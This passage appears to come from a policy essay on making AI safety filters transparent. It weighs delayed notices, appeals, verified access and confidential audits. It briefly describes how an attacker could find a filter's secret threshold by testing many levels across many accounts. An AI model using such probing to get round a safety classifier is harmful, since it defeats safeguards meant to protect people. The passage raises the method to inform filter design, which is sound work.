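| Confidential audit | Nothing about their own requests, but possibly the filter's overall error rate | Almost nothing, unless an auditor leaks it |

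Only a notice lets the student know that a particular answer is unreliable, but it also helps an attacker the most. A company could reduce that help by delaying the notice, much as the Amsterdam court let X give the day of an action instead of the exact time. For example, it could tell users at the end of each day that it had limited some of their answers on a subject. In the earlier example of a secret threshold, an attacker with one account would then need seven days for seven tests instead of a few minutes. An attacker with 127 accounts could test 127 levels at once and find the threshold the next day. The delay also means that the student might hand in the essay before the notice arrives.

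Appeals are most practical for narrow filters. Suppose a service handles a billion requests a day, its filter acts on 0.03% of them and users appeal against 1% of those decisions. At five minutes each, the resulting 3,000 daily appeals would take about 31 people working eight-hour days to review. If the filter acted on 5% of requests, the company would need more than 5,000 reviewers. Appeals also depend on notices, because users can't appeal against a decision they don't know about.

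Verified access helps people with a professional need. The revised system card for Fable 5 (Anthropic, 2026) describes a programme that gives approved users access to Mythos 5's biology capabilities for specific beneficial purposes. A university laboratory may find it worthwhile to apply, but a student with one question about venom won't. A freelance researcher may have no institution to vouch for them.

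An outside auditor can check a filter without revealing its threshold. Anthropic already has outside evaluators test different versions of its models, including some without the training that makes them refuse harmful requests. A company could also give auditors a random sample of flagged requests. With 400 requests, the auditors could estimate the share of harmless ones to within about five percentage points. They would be reading people's private questions, so the company would have to remove personal details or ask users for permission.

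An audit can also limit how long a company keeps a filter secret. A company with a strong reason to withhold notices could tell the auditors when the secrecy begins and agree with them on an end date. After that date, it could tell users which of their answers it had changed and let them challenge those decisions.
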